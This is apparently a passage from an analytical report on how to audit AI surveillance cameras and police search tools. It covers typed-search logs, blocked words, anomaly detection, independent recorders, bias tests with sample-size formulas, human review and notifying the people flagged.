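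The closest safeguard in use is Flock's transparency portal, a web page where a police agency publishes its policy, sharing partners and search activity. Flock's chief executive says more than 1,500 agencies have one (Langley, 2026, *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*). Flock has contracts with an estimated 7,000 agencies, so nearly four in five have no portal. The portals usually omit the typed search text, which contains the definition.

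Companies can publish the exact wording of searches, as Ring did with police video requests until it closed the request tool. Publication would have to be delayed, because a man in a blue shirt could be warned by seeing a live search for him. Shops would object that thieves could learn what to avoid from a list of suspect gestures. That is a fair point, though French ministers published the eight events the software could flag and the police still wanted it.

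### Closed lists and blocked words

Verkada advertises that its typed search leaves customers "no longer restricted to a predefined list" of attributes. A closed list removes that freedom, but it prevents users from requesting "acting suspiciously" and lets testers check every item before anyone uses it. The list also blocks harmless requests that nobody foresaw, as the Paris police discovered when a marten was chewing their cable.

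An operator can let a model describe events freely, then sort those descriptions into a fixed list of types. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested this on 27 published recordings from British police body cameras. AI models described what happened, and GPT-5 then assigned each event to one of 16 types, such as handcuffing, or marked it as unmapped. The list restricted what the software could report, but even in the best of four systems, 13.6% of the reported events had no support in the recording.

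Blocking words is a weaker version of the same idea. *Understanding Flock's Testing and Development Program* (Thomas, 2026) describes several levels of rules for typed searches. Searches for certain slurs and people's names return nothing. A search that might touch on free speech or religion brings up a warning, and a superior is alerted if the officer continues. In Dunwoody, Georgia, a Flock employee demonstrated the rules by typing "Star of David", which the system blocked, and "Cowboy hat", which it allowed.

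Two queries can't show how many others get through. Safeguards are probably weaker in some languages. High found in *Facebook's Search Interventions* that Facebook's warnings about harmful searches appeared much more often in English than in Spanish, and nobody appears to have published a similar test for camera products. Blocking also stops some legitimate searches. An officer investigating an attack on a synagogue might need to search for the blocked symbol, and when the EFF searched police logs for "roma", it had to exclude one agency because the word there was somebody's name.

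Logging blocked searches would be an easy way to spot possible misuse, such as an officer typing a slur. Verkada's administrators can check their logs for attempted inappropriate searches, according to SecurityInfoWatch. It is unclear whether Flock Safety logs all blocked searches. The company says its filters for immigration and reproductive care do not log prohibited queries, but Thomas says that every search is permanently logged and that Dunwoody's log shows the blocked one. The two statements may describe different filters.

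### Reading the logs

Atlanta's mayor ordered the police department to audit its 2026 Flock searches. Abusaid (2026) reported in September, in *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers*, that the auditors had referred about 79 of 115,578 searches (0.07%) for further review. The department now audits searches monthly. The police chief expected the investigation to take 60 days, but in mid-November the department again promised results within 60 days, according to 95.5 WSB's *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (2026). It is still unknown whether the 79 searches were misconduct or clerical errors.

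The department says the other 99.93% complied with policy. That figure may overstate compliance, because the police audited themselves and a false but plausible reason looks the same in a log as a true one.

Flock has automated part of this work with Audit Assistance, a tool launched in April 2026 that flags unusual behaviour such as searching for one plate under several case numbers, according to Kantra (2026). A Georgia sheriff credited it with uncovering three former deputies accused of tracking people they knew personally. Fortune reports that all of Flock's police customers must adopt the tool by 1 January, and that it will lock out users whose searches look abnormal until someone reviews them.

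This is anomaly detection applied to the police, and it probably shares a weakness with the camera software, in that misuse resembling a department's ordinary habits won't stand out. Case numbers were optional when Flock introduced them in July 2025, and a Washington Post review of misuse records found officers who often gave no details linking their searches to a case, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Where most officers leave out such details, a search without them isn't unusual.

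The ACLU (2026) objects that nobody has independently evaluated the tool, so the people arrested because of it could be 95% of the offenders or 5%. It also reports that officers got past an earlier Flock filter by typing "investigation" or "hehehe" as the reason for a search. An evaluator could estimate the tool's catch rate by running improper searches on purpose. If the tool flagged 30 out of 50, it would be catching about 60% of that kind of misuse, give or take 14 percentage points. The test might take a day.

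Someone also has to act on what the log shows. The Institute for Justice (2026) says its lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, showed that understaffed auditors cannot review records effectively. Security Management's *Clocking Flock* notes that many of Flock's new controls depend on customers enforcing them. A word search would have found the anti-Roma terms in police logs, but the EFF had to point them out. Some departments then promised to deal with the problem. But Fairfax County, Virginia, which had run more than 150 searches using such terms, defended the terms as existing case names.

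*OmniEye* (2026), a body-camera analysis tool developed with police in Rochester, New York, protects its log from later editing. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint linked to the entry before it, so changing or deleting an old entry visibly breaks the chain. The log records both the machine's findings and any human corrections. Such a log would have preserved a record of the software's part in the French tunnel case, but it can't stop someone from entering a false reason.

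### Unannounced audits

Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, has proposed taking record-keeping away from camera operators. *Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) described the scheme in October. A city's AI would run behind a firewall controlled by an independent body called the Recorder. Before any result left the system, the operator would have to declare which cameras it came from, the time range and the purpose. The Recorder, without seeing the footage or the result, would decide whether the rules permit that use and log the decision in a form that is hard to alter.

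An operator could claim to be looking for a missing child while doing something else. Unannounced audits are supposed to catch this by comparing the declaration with what the operator released. Offenders could face fines, prosecution and public exposure. Fujii's earlier version of this scheme, designed for self-driving cars in *Governing AI Output in Autonomous Driving* (2025), also used rewards for whistleblowers.

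Fujii sets the penalties by a simple rule. If $q$ is the chance of being caught, $S$ the cost of the punishment and $B$ the benefit of misuse, then misuse should not pay:

$$q \times S > B$$

Suppose auditors check a random 1% of results and recognise misuse whenever they see it. The Florida deputy who allegedly searched 300 times for one woman would have had a 95% chance of being caught at least once ($1 - 0.99^{300}$). An officer who looked up an ex-partner once would have a 1% chance of being caught. To deter that search, the punishment would have to be at least 100 times as large as the benefit, and a stalker's benefit is hard to measure.

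Fujii's scheme sets no minimum audit frequency or penalty, and he wants to adjust both from experience. He suggests that a court or another independent body could run the Recorder, but no institution has taken on the job. Anyone who bypassed the firewall would leave no record, and operators could gain influence over the Recorder that oversees them.

The scheme also takes the rules as given. A city that allowed alerts for "loitering" could pass every audit while guards moved the same teenagers on each afternoon. The audits cover only results that leave the system, so they would not show whom the software ignored. Requiring operators to declare the typed definition along with the purpose would help, because auditors could then see, for example, that an operator who declared "public safety" had typed "person in a hood".

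### Testing the sentence before using it

Before a system goes live, a shop or council can test it for definition blindness, which means that its scores stay the same whatever the user types. Staff could film 20 pairs of scenes with the camera they plan to use. In each pair, one scene would show a person waiting by the entrance for ten minutes and the other would show someone running past. Staff would score each pair twice, first with a definition of waiting and then with a definition of running. A system that follows definitions should score the waiting scene higher the first time and the running scene higher the second time. A definition-blind system would fail all 20 pairs because the order of the scores would not change.

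The two scenes used to test a definition need the same camera and background, because the general models that Song and Lee tested did well on clips spliced from different videos but failed on natural ones. Staff should also test several wordings of the definition and include harmless people who might confuse the software, such as a wheelchair user or someone in a hood waiting for a bus.

Such a test would have exposed the weakness that LaGoVAD's good overall score hid. The manager who took an absence of loitering flags as proof that nobody loitered would also have had a warning. The test takes a few days of staff time, and someone has to repeat it whenever the vendor replaces the model. Vendors don't appear to publish tests like this of their own products. Staged scenes are tidier than real ones, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

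### How many clips does an audit need?

Testing whether the software wrongly flags one group more than another takes far more footage. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two groups' false alarm rates. The usual formula for the number of harmless clips needed from each group is:

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For false-alarm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 2 in 1,000, the audit needs about 23,500 clips per group, with about 24 false alarms expected in one group and 47 in the other.

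| False alarm rates | Harmless clips needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.12% | about 431,000 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 0.1% and 0.5% | about 2,900 |
| 0.1% and 2% | about 450 |

Suppose a small town's cameras film 5,000 people a day, and 100 of them use a wheelchair or walking frame. The town would need 235 days to collect 23,500 clips of them, and the vendor might have replaced the model by then. For a group of only ten people a day, it would take more than six years. If the higher rate were correct, the software would also wrongly flag disabled people about 47 times before the town could establish that there was a problem.

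In practice the problem is worse, because the formula assumes that each clip is independent. In a small town, the 100 daily clips may keep showing the same 60 people. If the software misreads one man's walk every morning, he alone could account for most of the difference. The audit would have found a real fault, but it would be weak evidence of how the software treats the next wheelchair user who moves there.

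Small towns can still find large disparities. The rough sleepers in the earlier station example had a false alarm rate of 2%, against 0.1% for everyone else, and 450 clips from each group would probably reveal that difference. To detect smaller differences, towns could pool their results, provided they use the same model version and the same wording. Without pooling, a small town's finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that the groups have equal false alarm rates. Even if the software raises no false alarms in 1,000 clips of a group, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000.

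Nearly everyone on camera is harmless, so staff need to examine only the flagged clips, about 70 in this example, and can estimate each group's share of passers-by from a sample. But this requires someone to record people's apparent race or disability, which many residents would dislike.

No camera operator appears to have published an audit of false alarms by group, and the available figures measure other things. The EFF cites data from Oak Park, Illinois, where 84% of the drivers stopped in Flock-related traffic incidents were Black, compared with 19% of residents. This disparity is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show how many alerts were wrong or who drives on those roads. Langley's figure of fewer than 9 errors per million alerts counts only errors that people reported. If they report one error in a hundred, the true number could be nearly 900 per million.

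### Checking what the software ignored

Reviewing a random sample of footage that raised no alert can show what the software missed. A thousand ten-second clips take under three hours to watch.

Such samples work well for common events but badly for rare ones. If 1% of unflagged passers-by were smoking, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten smokers, and reviewers could check whether these smokers looked different from the ones the software had flagged. In the station example, the software missed one incident among nearly 100,000 unflagged people, so a sample of the same size would have about a 1% chance of including it.

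Staging incidents is more informative for rare events, as the French evaluators wanted to do with unattended bags and simulated fires. If staff stage 30 incidents and the software catches all of them, it probably misses fewer than one in ten of that kind.

According to Mustafa and Husain, police mostly review body-camera recordings after complaints or known incidents rather than at random. They report that a year-long trial in London produced 12,212 hours of recordings. Watching even 1% of that would take 122 hours.

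Random checks also conflict with privacy, because reviewers watch people whom nobody suspects and operators have to keep footage long enough to sample it. Flock now recommends deleting license plate data after seven days instead of 30. A camera operator who deleted footage on the same schedule would need to draw a sample every week.

### What human review catches

The main worry about having a person check each flag is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. In a 1999 study by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed more of the events it failed to report than those without it, and many followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments showed it was wrong.

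Camera flags are often wrong, and staff who see nine false flags out of ten may start to ignore them, as some supervisors at Willesden Green seem to have done. As the software improves, automation bias becomes more likely instead. A reviewer using Mustafa and Husain's best system would see about six supported events for every unsupported one, and might well stop opening the footage. Mustafa and Husain treat human review as something to test, but have not yet done so.

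A control room could measure the bias by planting false alerts and counting how many the staff accept. Airport security does something similar when scanners insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The planted clips could show the same harmless act by people of different ages or races, to test the staff's own bias as well. Hiding the software's label until the reviewer has written down what the clip shows may also help, though it adds a few seconds per alert.

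Review also fails if its result doesn't reach everyone. In Baltimore County, the security staff correctly rejected the gun alert, but the principal acted on the original alert. Sending alerts to reviewers first would have prevented this, though it would delay the response to a real gun by the length of the check. The delay does no harm when an alert concerns a crisp packet or a bench. For guns, a school could alert the reviewers and the principal at the same time, as long as a cancellation reaches everyone who received the alert.

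### Consent and expiry dates

People can't opt out of a camera on their street, as an article from Dublin City University points out. The article reports research finding that people may feel differently about video sensors in their own neighbourhood than about sensors in cities generally. A city-wide poll is therefore poor evidence that the residents of a particular street consent to cameras there.

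Fujii's standard for consent is stricter. People must say they accept the cameras, their reason must be that they have benefited or come to no harm, and they must not have changed their routes, what they say or whether they attend assemblies. In his own earlier experiment, he put 11 cameras on streetlight poles and notified all 2,218 households in the area. Residents gave favourable opinions, but the experiment didn't meet this standard because he didn't measure whether anyone behaved differently.

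Elected councils can end a contract. Fortune reports that dozens of cities and agencies have dropped Flock, mostly after abuses came to light. Oakland has a privacy commission that reviews surveillance technology before the council votes, but no study appears to have measured whether such bodies reduce wrong flags. A council would need to approve categories of request and see the register regularly to have any control over typed definitions. Even then, a majority vote does little to protect people who sleep rough, since some voters may want the cameras in order to move them on.

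Each definition would have an expiry date and switch off unless its owner renewed it. An alert for a suspect in a blue shirt could expire at the end of the day, and one for loitering after three months. To renew a definition, the owner would report how many flags it raised, how many were right and what staff did about them. TfL's bike and scooter alerts probably would not have been renewed.

An end date alone achieves little. The French Parliament extended its trial to 2030 even though few alerts had led to any action. Renewal should depend on a test, set before anyone sees the results, that the system can fail.

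### Telling the person

Notifying everyone the software flags would be impractical and would make privacy worse, because the operator would have to identify about 100 harmless strangers a day to contact them. It makes more sense to tell people when a guard or officer acts on a flag. A printed slip could give the time, the camera, the exact definition, the name of the definition's owner and a way to complain. This would take the guard perhaps a minute.

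That would have changed several cases. Grace Knowles would have received the claim of "suspicious travel patterns" in writing instead of as a remark at the roadside. The tunnel trespasser's lawyer would have known that software had raised the alarm. A shopper could point out that she had paid for the bottle in her bag, and a man told to leave a bench could argue that the definition shouldn't cover sitting down for ten minutes.

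Mustafa and Husain argue that police AI is acceptable only if people can trace each claim to the footage, see where the system fails and contest it. Their design gives every reported event a start and end time, so a reviewer can find it in the recording. But they did not measure whether people can contest errors in practice, and no public trial of behaviour-detecting cameras appears to have done so. People also need the footage to still exist when they complain. If an operator deletes it after seven days, a complaint in the second week comes too late, so any flag that leads to action should stop the recording from being deleted.

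### Do audits improve these systems or legitimise them?

Supporters of audits can point to Ring, which gave Friedman and colleagues access to internal documents and staff and made more than 100 changes. Friedman and colleagues estimate that these changes took thousands of hours of employees' time. They say that their reports are "not a seal of approval" and that an audit can also influence other vendors. Abolishing the systems would also give up benefits. Langley says that Flock detected over 1,000 missing people in July 2026, although that is the company's own count.

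Critics reply that audits mostly help vendors keep selling. Ring approached the auditors, set some limits on what they could publish, and refused to let them reveal how many videos residents had shared with the police. Friedman and colleagues acknowledged that the company had its own motives. The Institute for Justice calls Flock's new safeguards "window dressing". The EFF wants cities to end their contracts because it thinks a searchable network of thousands of cameras makes discrimination inevitable when enforcement fails.

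Companies can also abandon voluntary safeguards. Friedman and colleagues cite a success at Axon, a police body camera maker that agreed to keep face recognition off its cameras after its ethics board objected. Most of the board resigned in 2022 over Axon's plan for Taser-armed drones, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing face recognition on Axon cameras.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the EFF found the anti-Roma searches in audit logs and wants officials to demand a complete audit before ending their contracts. Without logs, the critics would have had far less evidence. In France, many shops ignore the ban on gesture-detection software, and the ban has produced no official record of what that software flags.

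The value of an audit depends partly on the definition. Auditors can check whether a person was on the tracks, and a system that fails often enough can be switched off. If the definition is "acting suspiciously", reviewers would only be comparing their own suspicions with the model's output. The resulting accuracy figure would mean very little, but a vendor could still use it in marketing. Critics are right that a ban makes more sense for definitions like that. For the rest, an audit can improve the system if the operator commits beforehand to a result that would end its use.
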